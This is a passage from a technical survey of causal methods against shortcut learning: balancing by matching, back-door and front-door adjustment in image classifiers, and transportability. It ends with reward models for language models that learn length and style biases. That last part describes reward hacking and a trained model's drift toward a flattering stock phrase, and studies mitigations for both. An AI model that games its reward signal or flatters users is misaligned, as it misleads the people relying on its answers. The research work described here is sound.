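If the algorithm treats the archive as a single domain and draws each photograph once, with a = 1, it adds a camel in a pasture for each of the 82 cows in pastures, and a cow in a pasture for each of the 18 camels in pastures. The resampled data has 100 cows and 100 camels in pastures, and the same numbers in deserts. But the 100 camels in pastures come from only 18 photographs, which each appear 5.6 times on average.

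The algorithm matches examples within each domain, so a full set of matches also makes the classes equally common in every domain and removes any label–domain correlation. In the X-ray data of Zech and colleagues, matching would equalise the prevalence of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH. Only 1.2% of the NIH images show pneumonia, so each would appear about 83 times in one pass through the data, and a large network might memorise them. Matching also needs some overlap between the classes, because a cow in a pasture would have no suitable match if every camel stood in a desert.

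Finding the closest match for every image takes time that grows with the square of the dataset's size, so Wang and colleagues suggest doing it once, before training.

### How many matches to use

If every match is exact, a class that makes up a share p of the pictures with a given z in some domain has the following share after matching:

(1/(a + 1)) · [a/(m − 1) + p · (m − a − 1)/(m − 1)].

With a = m − 1, this is 1/m for every class. Smaller values of a leave some of the correlation in place. The table gives an example with ten classes, where one class accounts for 90% of the pictures of a certain colour.

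| Matches per picture | Common class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 45.6% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 18.9% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% |

Four matches give most of the benefit. Exact matches are rare in practice, so using more matches adds more errors. In an experiment with ten-colour digits, accuracy in the test domain first rose with the number of matches, a, then levelled off and declined slightly. Wang and colleagues chose a = 4 for that dataset, based on accuracy in the training domains.

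The DomainNet experiments, with 345 classes, used a = 5 out of a possible 344. Even with exact matches, a class with a 90% share would still have a 15% share after resampling, about 61 times that of a typical other class and far from the theorem's balanced distribution.

### What the VAE must learn

The propensity score depends on z, which nobody observes. The VAE therefore models the image given the label. Its encoder receives the image and the label, its decoder receives z and the label, and the prior over z depends on both class and domain. In domain e, training maximises

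E[log p(x|z, y)] − KL(q_e(z|x, y) ‖ p_e(z|y)).

The decoder receives the class as an input, so z does not have to store it. After training, Bayes' rule turns the prior p_e(z|y) and the class frequencies into the score p_e(y|z).

The identifiability theorem extends the identifiable VAE by using class and domain together as the additional observed variable. It assumes that f is invertible and that, given class and domain, the n dimensions of z are independent and each follows an exponential-family distribution with k parameters. A model that fits the data perfectly then recovers the sufficient statistics of z up to a linear transformation and a shift. These differences do not affect the matching, because each image keeps the same p(y|z).

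The theorem also needs nk + 1 combinations of class and domain whose prior parameters differ from one another in nk linearly independent ways. The training data supply one combination per class in each domain, so

number of classes × number of training domains > n · k.

LaCIM, by contrast, required at least 12 domains for 64 Gaussian dimensions, whatever the number of classes. The table shows the limits for the datasets in the paper. VLCS has five classes from four collections of photographs, Office-Home has 65 classes in four styles, DomainNet has six styles, and TerraIncognita contains camera-trap pictures from four of the locations that Beery and colleagues studied. One domain is always kept for testing.

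| Dataset | Classes | Training domains | Most dimensions if k = 2 | Dimensions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 (with k = 1) |
| Ten-colour digits | 10 | 2 | 9 | 16 (with k = 1) |
| Rotated digits | 10 | 5 | 24 | 16 (with k = 1) |
| VLCS | 5 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| PACS | 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| TerraIncognita | 10 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Office-Home | 65 | 3 | 97 | 64 |
| DomainNet | 345 | 5 | 862 | 64 |

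Fixing the variance of a Gaussian dimension lowers k from 2 to 1, which allowed Wang and colleagues to use three dimensions for two-class Colored MNIST.

Having enough combinations of class and domain is necessary for the theorem to apply, but not sufficient. In Colored MNIST, only the frequency of the colours changes between the domains. All other features, such as stroke thickness, depend at most on the class, and two classes can differ in only one direction. The four combinations therefore give at most two independent directions, one for colour and one for everything else, so the theorem does not cover a model with three dimensions.

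The limit of seven dimensions for VLCS is a serious restriction for photographs. Those seven numbers would have to describe background, lighting, pose and everything else about a picture except its class and some random noise. If the VAE instead stored part of an animal's shape in z, the algorithm would match each cow with the most cow-like camels, removing some of the information the classifier needs.

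### Results on coloured digits

The main demonstration uses a ten-class version of Colored MNIST in which 25% of the labels are wrong and each class has its own colour. According to the paper, a digit receives the colour of its class with probability 0.1 or 0.2 in the two training domains and 0.9 in the test domain. These probabilities must be the wrong way round. With ten colours, a probability of 0.1 would make colour and class independent, and ERM would have hardly any shortcut to learn. Yet ERM scored only 14.25% in the test domain, and the paper describes ordinary training batches in which most 6s are blue and most 1s are red. In the original dataset by Arjovsky and colleagues, the same three numbers are the probabilities that a digit does not receive the colour of its label. If they mean the same here, colour matches the label for 90% and 80% of the digits in the two training domains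 and for 10% of the test digits.

Ten percent is chance level when there are ten colours, so colour is useless in this test domain. In the two-class version, colour is misleading because it indicates the wrong class 90% of the time. The table shows test accuracy when the experimenters chose the settings using the training domains. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, and CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains.

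| Dataset and batches | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, ordinary | 14.3% | 13.1% | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| Ten classes, balanced | 69.8% | 63.8% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| Two classes, ordinary | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Two classes, balanced | 37.6% | 31.1% | 17.0% | 57.2% |

No classifier that ignores colour can score above 75% on either dataset. With ten classes, balanced training comes close to this limit. When Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation in the test domain, the accuracy of ordinary ERM fell steadily as colour became less reliable, while the accuracy of ERM with balanced batches hardly changed. They also used the VAE to redraw digits with the same z but a different label. As intended, the shape changed while the colour and some of the writing style stayed the same.

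With two classes, three of the four methods still did worse than chance. One match per picture is enough for complete balance here, so the matches must have been poor. One reason may be that there were only four combinations of class and domain, compared with 20. The two tests also differ in difficulty, because any remaining reliance on colour does more damage when colour is reversed than when it is random. Choosing the settings on the test domain raised the accuracy of IRM with balanced batches from 31.1% to 69.7%, with a margin of ±16.5 points over three runs.

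### Seven datasets

Wang and colleagues then ran the method on DomainBed, a public test suite for domain generalization. Each domain serves once as the test domain, and the table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, balanced | CORAL | CORAL, balanced | Change for CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 60.1 | 51.5 | 66.6 | +15.1 |
| Rotated digits | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 97.7 | −0.3 |
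| VLCS | 77.5 | 76.1 | 78.8 | 76.4 | −2.4 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 86.7 | +0.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 67.1 | 68.7 | 69.6 | +0.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 | 47.0 | −0.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 43.9 | +2.4 |
| Average | 66.6 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 69.7 | +2.2 |

The average of 69.7% beat all 20 earlier methods in the comparison, of which plain CORAL was the best. However, the seven changes in the last column add up to 15.6 points, and Colored MNIST accounts for 15.1 of them. On the other six datasets, balancing raised accuracy by an average of 0.1 points for CORAL and 0.5 points for ERM. CORAL's gain on Colored MNIST comes from a single test domain, the one with reversed colours, where accuracy rose from 9.9% to 57.2%. In the other two domains it fell by about one point.

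Results differed across the six datasets. On VLCS, accuracy fell with all four training methods, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the small number of classes and domains. In the rotated digits, every class is equally common at every angle, so there is no correlation to remove and matching can only add errors.

On DomainNet, accuracy rose with all four methods. With CORAL it rose for all six styles, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the large number of classes, which allows the VAE to have more dimensions. The gains could also have other causes. Balanced batches contain a + 1 pictures for every one drawn, so if B was the same in both conditions, each training step on DomainNet used six times as many images. Matching also makes the classes more equally common, regardless of the quality of z. The paper does not include a comparison with partners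 drawn at random from other classes, which would have separated these effects. The largest gains on DomainNet were for IRM (33.9% to 40.5%) and Group DRO (33.3% to 40.8%), but these only brought the two methods up to the level of ordinary ERM.

### Balancing on a known attribute

The VAE is unnecessary if the attribute is already recorded. The simplest way to use the recorded attribute is subsampling. In the archive of 200 photographs, the rarest combinations of animal and landscape have 18 photographs each. Keeping 18 of every combination discards 128 photographs and leaves 72 in which the landscape does not help predict the animal.

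Reweighting keeps all 200 photographs. Each cow in a pasture gets a weight of 0.61 and each camel in a pasture a weight of 2.78, so that each combination counts as 50 photographs. For estimating an average, the weighted archive is equivalent to about 118 equally weighted photographs by the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², compared with the 72 that subsampling leaves. But weights have little effect on a network large enough to memorise its training data. Once its loss on every photograph is close to zero, so is any weighted sum of the losses. Repeating pictures to balance a batch has the same weakness, while subsampling avoids it by removing the surplus pictures.

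Wang and colleagues describe two methods, one by Makar and colleagues and one by Puli and colleagues, that reweight the data by a recorded attribute and then add a penalty to make the classifier's features or predictions invariant. Both need only one training domain, whereas causal balancing needs several, but they protect only against changes involving the chosen attribute.

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, changes the weights during training. It looks for the classifier f that minimises the largest loss in any group g,

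min_f max_g R_g(f),

by repeatedly giving more weight to the groups with larger errors. What it learns depends on how the user defines the groups. On DomainBed the groups are the training domains. In Colored MNIST, the colour-only classifier has a lower loss than the shape-only one in both training domains. The worst domain therefore favours colour, and Group DRO without balancing scored 10.0% in the test domain.

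If the colours were recorded, the user could instead make each combination of label and colour a group. The colour-only classifier would then have a loss of 1.90 in the two groups where colour and label disagree, while the shape-only classifier would have a loss of 0.56 in all four groups, so the same algorithm would now favour shape. Group DRO also differs from balancing in not aiming for equal weights. If the labels in one group are unusually noisy, it gives that group more weight even when the attribute is already independent of the class.

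### Balancing without a record of the attribute

A classifier's mistakes can substitute for the missing record, because when a classifier relies on colour, most of the digits it gets wrong are those whose colour disagrees with their label. A method called PI uses this pattern by training on mixtures of the examples an earlier classifier got right and those it got wrong. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, PI scored 69.7% on the ten-colour digits, almost the same as ERM with balanced batches at 69.8%. On this dataset, estimating z with a VAE had no clear advantage over using the classifier's errors.

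*On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) extends the matching procedure to data without class labels. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on pairs of related inputs, such as two altered copies of one photograph. The paper treats one member of each pair as the label of the other. The propensity score then lists the probability of each stand-in label in the batch, given the hidden feature s. The paper proves that, as with class labels, a batch whose matched pictures have identical scores behaves like a sample from a distribution in which the hidden feature and the stand-in label are uncorrelated. Here too, the guarantee does not cover matches that are only close.

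## Back-door and front-door adjustment inside a classifier

Causal balancing changes only the training batches. Other methods build an adjustment formula into the classifier, whose output is then meant to be P(y|do(x)), the probability of label y if someone intervened to set the image to x. *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (2023), a survey, lists several image classifiers that use the do-operator, including some based on the back-door formula, which weights each value of a confounder by how common it is overall.

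### A dictionary of artefacts

Close-up photographs of skin lesions often contain ink marks, scale bars and other artefacts. If these are more common with one diagnosis than another, a classifier may learn them as a shortcut. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalProto, a network designed to prevent this. Like other prototype classifiers, it compares an image with stored examples so that a doctor can see which earlier cases resemble it.

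CausalProto works in four steps:

1. One encoder computes features z_c of the lesion, and another computes features z_s of the artefacts. Nobody labels the artefacts.
2. A penalty discourages z_c and z_s from sharing information.
3. The network learns 10 lesion prototypes and 50 artefact prototypes. It regularly replaces each lesion prototype with the features of the nearest real training image of the same class.
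4. To classify an image, the network combines its z_c with each artefact prototype p_m in turn and averages the 50 predictions:

P(y|do(x)) ≈ (1/50) Σ_m softmax(F(z_c, p_m)).

Here F is a small network that gives each diagnosis a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Jia and colleagues say that they compute this average with the normalised weighted geometric mean (NWGM), an approximation that moves the average inside the softmax:

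average of softmax(scores) ≈ softmax(average of scores).

The right side is the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. This holds because softmax divides exp(score) by a sum that is the same for every class, and the rescaling cancels those sums. If one artefact prototype gives melanoma a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.40, the true average is 0.70 and the NWGM is 0.89, so the NWGM gives very confident predictions more weight. The approximation saves time when the scores are a linear function of the features, because one can then average the features and run the last layer once. But the paper's printed formula averages the softmax outputs, so it does not use the NWGM.

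The equal weights of 1/50 are also a simplification, because the back-door formula weights each artefact by its frequency and the training images are not spread evenly across the 50 prototypes. The entropy of their assignments is between 3.2 and 3.6 on the three datasets, while an even spread would give 3.9 in natural logarithms.

A bigger problem is that the dictionary is the same for every image, so the prediction depends on the image only through z_c. If z_c contains traces of an ink mark, averaging over the dictionary will not remove them. Training compares the averaged prediction with the recorded diagnosis, so a flexible enough network learns P(y|z_c), an ordinary conditional probability. A true back-door estimate would first learn P(y|z_c, z_s) from each image's own artefact features and only then average.

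The protection against artefacts therefore has to come from the penalty in step 2. An auxiliary network predicts z_c from z_s, and the penalty measures how much more probable true pairs are than mismatched ones under this network. Jia and colleagues present the penalty as an upper bound on the information the two codes share, but this holds only if the auxiliary network is accurate. If its predictions did not depend on z_s, the penalty would be zero however much information the codes shared. Funke and colleagues proved that if lesions and artefacts are correlated in the training data, making the codes independent must remove some information about one of them.

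The experiments used dermoscopic images from HAM10000 and ISIC 2019, and smartphone photographs from PAD-UFES-20. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis.

| Method | HAM10000 | ISIC 2019 | PAD-UFES-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 73.5% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype network | 71.0% | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| Group DRO | 76.0% | 71.2% | 63.0% |
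| CausalVAE | 76.4% | 71.2% | 63.0% |
| CausalProto without the penalty | 75.2% | 69.0% | 64.0% |
| CausalProto without the averaging | 77.0% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| CausalProto | 80.5% | 75.0% | 70.0% |

The averaging adds 3.5 to 4 points, and the penalty adds 5 to 6. The averaging raises plain accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, so its benefit is mostly in the rarer diagnoses. Jia and colleagues did not try a dictionary of random vectors, which would have shown whether the content of the prototypes matters.

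All the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so any correlation between artefacts and diagnoses probably held in both. A classifier that ignored a useful artefact should then lose accuracy, as the pneumonia networks did at their training hospitals once the hospital no longer predicted the diagnosis. CausalProto's higher scores show that it classifies images from these collections well, but they are no evidence that it avoids shortcuts.

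### The front-door formula

When the confounder is unrecorded, the front-door formula instead uses an observed variable m between x and y. It requires that x affects y only through m, that no hidden variable affects both x and m, and that every hidden path between m and y runs through x.

The derivation splits the effect of x into two parts.

1. Nothing confounds x and m, so P(m|do(x)) = P(m|x).
2. The confounder links m and y only through x, so the back-door formula with x as the recorded variable gives P(y|do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y|m,x′) P(x′).
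3. Since x acts on y only through m, chaining the two parts gives

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_m P(m|x) Σ_x′ P(y|m,x′) P(x′).

The inner sum runs over all values x′ that the image could have had, and x itself appears only in P(m|x).

Suppose an assistant looks at animal photographs and ticks a box on a form if he sees horns. A second person, who sees only the form, writes down "cow" or "camel". Countries differ in how often photographs show horns and in how readily the second person writes "cow", but nobody has recorded the country.

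| Photograph | Share of all photographs | Labelled "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Horns, box ticked | 40% | 86% |
| Horns, box not ticked | 10% | 46% |
| No horns, box ticked | 10% | 54% |
| No horns, box not ticked | 40% | 14% |

Of the photographs with horns, 78% have the label "cow", partly because of the country. Half of all photographs show horns, so the inner sum, which averages over photographs with and without horns, is (0.86 + 0.54)/2 = 0.70 for a ticked box and (0.46 + 0.14)/2 = 0.30 for an empty one. The assistant ticks the box for 80% of the photographs with horns, so P(cow|do(horns)) = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62. This means that if somebody drew horns on randomly chosen photographs, 62% would get the label "cow".

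### Contrastive causal learning

*Domain Generalization via Contrastive Causal Learning* (Miao, Yuan and Kuang, 2022) builds this formula into a classifier called the Contrastive Causal Model (CCM). In its graph, the category of the object affects both the image and the label, and the image also affects the label through "prior knowledge", which serves as m. The domain affects the object, the category and the background. Computing the losses separately for each domain holds the domain fixed, which leaves the category as the only confounder.

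| Term | How the network estimates it |
|---|---|
| m | Features of earlier training images, kept in a queue that drops the oldest |
| P(m\|x) | Similarity between the features of the new image and each stored feature, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| P(x′) | Similarity of x′ to the other images in the batch, so common kinds of image weigh more |
| P(y\|m,x′) | A small network that receives a stored feature and the features of x′ |

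A slowly changing copy of the feature network fills the queue, so old and new features stay comparable. Training combines an ordinary classification loss, a classification loss on the front-door output, and a similarity loss that draws images of the same class together.

According to Miao and colleagues, each image has no access to the others in its batch at test time. If the inner sum then contains only the image itself, the formula reduces to Σ_m P(m|x) P(y|m,x), which equals P(y|x). A front-door estimate would need other images, for instance from the training set.

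They tested CCM on three datasets from DomainBed, with settings chosen on the training domains.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 66.0% |
| SagNet, the best rival | 86.3% | 68.1% | 48.6% | 67.7% |
| CCM, classification loss only | 86.2% | 69.3% | 47.2% | 67.6% |
| CCM without the front-door loss | 86.1% | 69.7% | 48.4% | 68.1% |
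| CCM without the similarity loss | 86.5% | 69.3% | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| CCM | 87.0% | 69.7% | 48.6% | 68.4% |

The paper labels the third row as the version without the classification and front-door losses. This label must be a misprint, because removing the classification loss alone lowers the average to 11.3%. The row most likely shows results with only the classification loss.

On that reading, 1.6 of CCM's 2.4 points over ERM come from a loss that is nearly the same as ERM's. CCM's loss is the usual cross-entropy, averaged within each domain, and the classifier never receives the domain number. Differences in training settings are a more likely source of those 1.6 points than causal reasoning. The front-door loss accounts for 0.3 points.

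CCM also departs from the formula's conditions. In the example with the form, the box was a real step between the photograph and the label. The features in CCM's queue come from a network trained after an annotator had labelled the photographs, so they cannot have been a step in the labelling and at best resemble what the annotator noticed.

### What a change of pixels can change

Both methods aim at P(y|do(x)), and whether that is a sensible target depends on where the label comes from. If the disease causes the image, as in an X-ray, changing the pixels does not change whether the patient is ill, so P(y|do(x)) = P(y). For the Mount Sinai X-rays, it would be 34.2% for every image. P(y|do(x)) also equals P(y) in CSG and LaCIM, whose graph has no arrow from image to label.

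| Where the label comes from | P(y\|do(x)) |
|---|---|
| A biopsy, or anything else that does not depend on the image | P(y), the same for every image |
| An annotator who sees only the image | P(y\|x), so no adjustment is necessary |
| A radiologist who sees the image and the patient's chart | In general, neither P(y) nor P(y\|x) |

Adjustment is useful only in the last case. There, P(y|do(x)) is the diagnosis that radiologists would give on average if somebody filed the same image with the charts of randomly chosen patients. A hospital may not want to predict that.

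The dermoscopy paper describes its causal graph inconsistently. Jia and colleagues first give the path as Y ← S → X, a back-door path in which artefacts S affect both the diagnosis Y and the image X. Later they call S → X → Y a back-door path, but as written it is a chain. The artefacts then affect the diagnosis only through the image, so P(y|do(x)) already equals P(y|x) and no adjustment is needed.

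The earlier version does not justify their formula either. Their graph includes the pathology C, which produces the image and presumably determines the diagnosis. This opens another back-door path, X ← C → Y, which remains open after adjusting for S. Adjusting for both C and S would give P(y) unless the image itself affects the diagnosis. The network's formula, which keeps z_c and averages over artefacts, better matches P(y|do(c)), the distribution of diagnoses if somebody changed the disease and left the artefacts alone. That quantity is meaningful, but it equals P(y|c) because the paper assumes that C and S are independent.

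### Labels that people produce from images

In *Improving Self-supervision on Out-of-distribution Robustness through Causal Transportability*, Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) answer the objection by choosing the case in which the target makes sense. They draw an arrow from image to label "on purpose", because people label pictures by looking at them. Hidden concepts, such as flippers and wings, affect the image and also influence the labeller directly, while the background affects only the image.

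The causal theory of transportability asks which quantities carry over from one domain to another. Its graphs contain a switch that points to every mechanism that differs between the domains. In this graph the switch points only to the image, since waterbirds may appear mostly over water in one domain and over land in the other. Mao and colleagues prove three propositions:

- P(y|x) does not carry over. Switch and concepts both affect the image, so conditioning on this common effect makes the label depend on the switch.
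- P(y|do(x)) does carry over, because setting the image cuts the arrow from the switch.
- Images and labels alone do not determine P(y|do(x)). Different models can fit the same data and disagree about it.

The second proposition assumes that the concepts are equally common in both domains. P(y|do(x)) is an average over the concepts, so it changes when their frequencies do. The proposition therefore does not cover hospitals with different rates of pneumonia. A quantity can also carry over between domains without being useful. If the label comes from a biopsy and prevalence is equal, P(y) is the same in both domains but provides no information about the individual image.

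To get around the third proposition, Mao and colleagues add assumptions. The published version of the paper, *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (2022), divides the image into low-level signals w, such as patches of blue, and causal factors z that summarise them, such as the shape of a waterbird. The labeller's decision depends on the image only through z, so P(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(z)). The signals w are correlated with the label for other reasons, and the back-door formula removes that correlation by averaging over the signals w′ of other images. With r as a learned representation of the image, the result is

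P(y|do(x)) = Σ_r P(r|x) Σ_x′ P(y|r,x′) P(x′).

This resembles the front-door formula, but according to a footnote, r only stands in for the image and its causal factors and is not a true intermediate step.

The network that computes P(y|r,x′) has to take the shape from r and everything else from x′. The network has little capacity and receives x′ as a bag of small patches, which destroys the overall shape. During training, x′ is another picture of the same class, so its patches already supply colour and texture, and the network can use r for the shape. At test time, the network averages over 10 samples of r and, for each, 256 random training images x′. Nothing guarantees that it will use r and x′ as intended. If the patches fully determine the shape, no real picture combines a waterbird's shape with a landbird's patches, and the network has to extrapolate to combinations that have no labels.

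| Test | ERM | New network, single pass | New network, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-class coloured digits | 8.3% | 38.8% | 51.4% |
| Birds, worst combination with background | 52.0% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet classes as art and cartoons | 37.8% | 35.7% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet classes as sketches | 27.4% | 24.9% | 29.5% |

The last two rows use features from SimCLR, a network trained without labels. Averaging helps in every row, though a single pass without it already gives most of the improvement on digits and birds. These results are better evidence for an adjustment than those of CausalProto or CCM, because here the correlation changes between training and test. On the birds, the method matches Group DRO (76.9%), which needs the background labels. On the digits, averaging lowers accuracy on data with the training correlation from 97.4% to 82.9%, as expected when a classifier gives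 up a useful cue. The ImageNet scores are the best reached on the test images, since those collections have no separate validation set.

Later work on transportability still depends on a known graph. In *Transportable Representations for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that one can bound a classifier's error in a new domain given assumptions about the graph.

### A graph of the learning process

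Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* that the graph of how data arise is the wrong one for analysing a classifier, because a classifier starts from the finished image. In their graph of representation learning, the image produces both the invariant features C and the spurious features S, and C determines the label Y. This leaves the connection between S and Y to be explained.

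If a hidden common cause connects them, C and Y are unconfounded, and adjusting for S would create a bias. If the connection comes from conditioning on a common effect, the learned embedding, during training, C and Y are confounded and adjusting for S is correct. A small example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a shadow on the lung and a positive blood test each occur in half of all patients, independently. A hospital admits 90% of patients with at least one of these and 10% of those with neither. After adjustment for admission, the probability of a positive test is 0.50 with a shadow and 0.66 without one, although the shadow has no effect on the test.

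Qin and colleagues choose the common-effect graph on the basis of an experiment. They prove that features unconfounded with the label predict it equally well in every domain, then show that ERM fails on coloured digits when the correlation between colour and label changes. But the theorem concerns a classifier that uses only C. ERM can also use colour, which predicts the label under either graph, so its failure doesn't show which graph is correct.

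Their reply replaces do(x) with do(c), which avoids the constant answer P(y) if C is a property of the animal or the patient. In their graph, however, a network computes C from pixels. Changing that computed value, like changing the pixels, does not change a patient's diagnosis, so the original objection still applies.

The resulting method weights each training example by 1/P(c|s), which makes rare combinations count for more. It takes the high-frequency part of an image (edges and fine detail) as C and the low-frequency part (broad areas of colour) as S, then clusters the features of each to estimate the probabilities. A second component mixes the low-frequency parts of different images to create extra training data. Adding both components to causal balancing with ERM raised average accuracy on six datasets from 72.3% to 73.4%.

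In the ablation, which covers five of those datasets, causal balancing alone averages 67.3%. Adding the weights gives 67.4%, adding the mixed images gives 67.0%, and adding both gives 68.5%. Neither component helps much on its own, so the experiment gives little support to the adjustment itself.

### Confounders described in words

The learned stand-in for the confounder is a weak point in all these methods. *Text-Driven Causal Representation Learning for Source-Free Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids learning it by naming the styles in words. The paper's method, TDCRL, trains a classifier on phrases such as "a cat in a sketch style" and then applies the classifier to images, using CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common feature space.

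The dictionary contains six styles: sketch, cartoon, photo, surrealism, minimalist and retro. A small network g is trained to turn the features of "a cat in a sketch style" into those of "a cat in a cartoon style". To classify an image, TDCRL converts its features into all six styles, averages the results and applies a linear classifier. Averaging before the classifier is the NWGM shortcut, which moves the average through the softmax and the last layer.

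Zhou and colleagues prove that their interventional probability equals P(y|f), where f is the part of the features that describes the class. The proof assumes that class and style are independent, which makes the back-door weights the same as the ordinary conditional weights. A classifier that can already isolate f therefore gains nothing from the do-operator.

| Method, average over four datasets | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
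|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with the phrase "a photo of a …" | 72.5% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| PromptTA, the best rival trained only on text | 74.9% | 80.8% | 83.9% |
| TDCRL without the training of g | 72.9% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| TDCRL | 75.5% | 81.7% | 84.6% |

Training g to change styles adds 2.6 points with the smallest image network and 1.3 with the largest. It also makes the style harder to recognise. On PACS with ViT-B/16, the loss of a style classifier rises from 0.34 to 1.15, where guessing among the four styles would give 1.39. Three of the four styles are named in the dictionary, so the test domains are not entirely new to the method. On VLCS, whose domains are collections of photographs, training g still adds 1.1 to 2.1 points.

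The training phrases combine every class with every style, so class and style are uncorrelated and an adjustment has no correlation to remove. Each phrase is also built from the class name, which makes the label a cause of the features, so P(y|do(features)), taken literally, would give every class the same probability. TDCRL's computation is closer to data augmentation in feature space, with the styles chosen by hand.

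## Reward models that favour length and style

Language models acquire a similar shortcut when developers train them on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they chose. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the usual Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

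P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Training maximises the log probability of the recorded choices, so the reward model is a classifier of pairs fitted by ERM. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the longer answer was chosen in about 60% of 700,000 comparisons. Bold type, stock opening phrases and agreement with the user can also correlate with preference. In these label–attribute correlations, the label is the choice and the attribute is length or style. Domain labels are usually missing. The 700,000 comparisons come from eight datasets, but none of the methods below uses the dataset as a domain, so IRM and LaCIM, which need several domains, have no direct counterpart here.

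A biased reward model also changes the data it will later score. Developers typically maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π_ref, and the best solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

If the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 60% of comparisons, its odds of winning are 1.5. With β = 0.1, a fully trained model multiplies the odds of giving the longer answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Researchers call exploiting such faults reward hacking.

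### A penalty on differences between lengths

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, draw a graph in which the prompt and answer T determine the true reward, and the true reward determines the label. A spurious factor Z, such as length, has its own arrow to the label, which represents biased annotators. They want the score to be counterfactually invariant, r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)), where T(z) is the text that would have arisen if Z had been z. Nobody can observe how a 100-word answer would have read at 50 words, so they enforce a weaker consequence, that scores are statistically independent of Z. They sort the answers into bins by length and minimise

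−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

averaged over the data, where y_w is the chosen answer, y_l the rejected one, and P_m the distribution of scores in bin m. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap between the averages of two distributions over a family of test functions.

This penalty works like DANN's matching of features across domains, with length bins in place of domains. A conditional version applies it separately to chosen and rejected answers, much as CDANN matches features within each class.

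One experiment shows why the conditional penalty is safer than the unconditional one. In its 1,727 artificial examples, the chosen answer began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer did in the other 20%. A reward model that ignored the phrase and scored every chosen answer d points above its rival would still score answers with the phrase 0.8d − 0.2d = 0.6d higher on average, so the unconditional penalty would penalise correct scores.

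When the language model was trained with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of test prompts. The figure was 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. This measure can exaggerate the improvement, because a single answer without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If the phrase were equally likely in every answer, 96.8% of answers would still contain it with the conditional penalty, compared with 99.8% for the ordinary reward model. The user's suggestion in these prompts is also the correct answer, so the experiment measures a verbal habit rather than agreement with false statements.

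Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. They selected the training data so that every positive review mentioned one concept, such as food. The table shows their results averaged over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how far the mention shifts predictions in either direction.

| Reviews | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, unconditional | Accuracy, conditional | Bias, ordinary | Bias, unconditional | Bias, conditional |
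|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty always gave the lowest bias, but on IMDB it lowered accuracy by 16 points. That loss matters because a model that guessed at random would have no bias. For length, Wang and colleagues report a better trade-off between brevity and quality than an ordinary reward model with a fixed length penalty achieves.

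### Borrowed and rewritten answers

The MMD penalty works only for an attribute named in advance, a requirement that data augmentation can avoid. In the causal graph behind RRM, the prompt and the two answers produce a contextual signal S, which reflects how well each answer serves the prompt. The answers alone produce an artefact A, such as length or format. Liu and colleagues prove that preference data cannot always show whether A directly affects the choice between answers, for instance when A and S are perfectly correlated.

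For each prompt, RRM borrows four answers from two other prompts. Pairing each of the prompt's own two answers with each borrowed one gives eight new comparisons, with the prompt's own answer labelled the winner. Pairing the borrowed answers with one another gives six more, which are labelled ties. Image augmentation simulates an intervention by editing the picture, whereas RRM changes the prompt and leaves the answer as it is, so the answer keeps its length and style but is no longer relevant.

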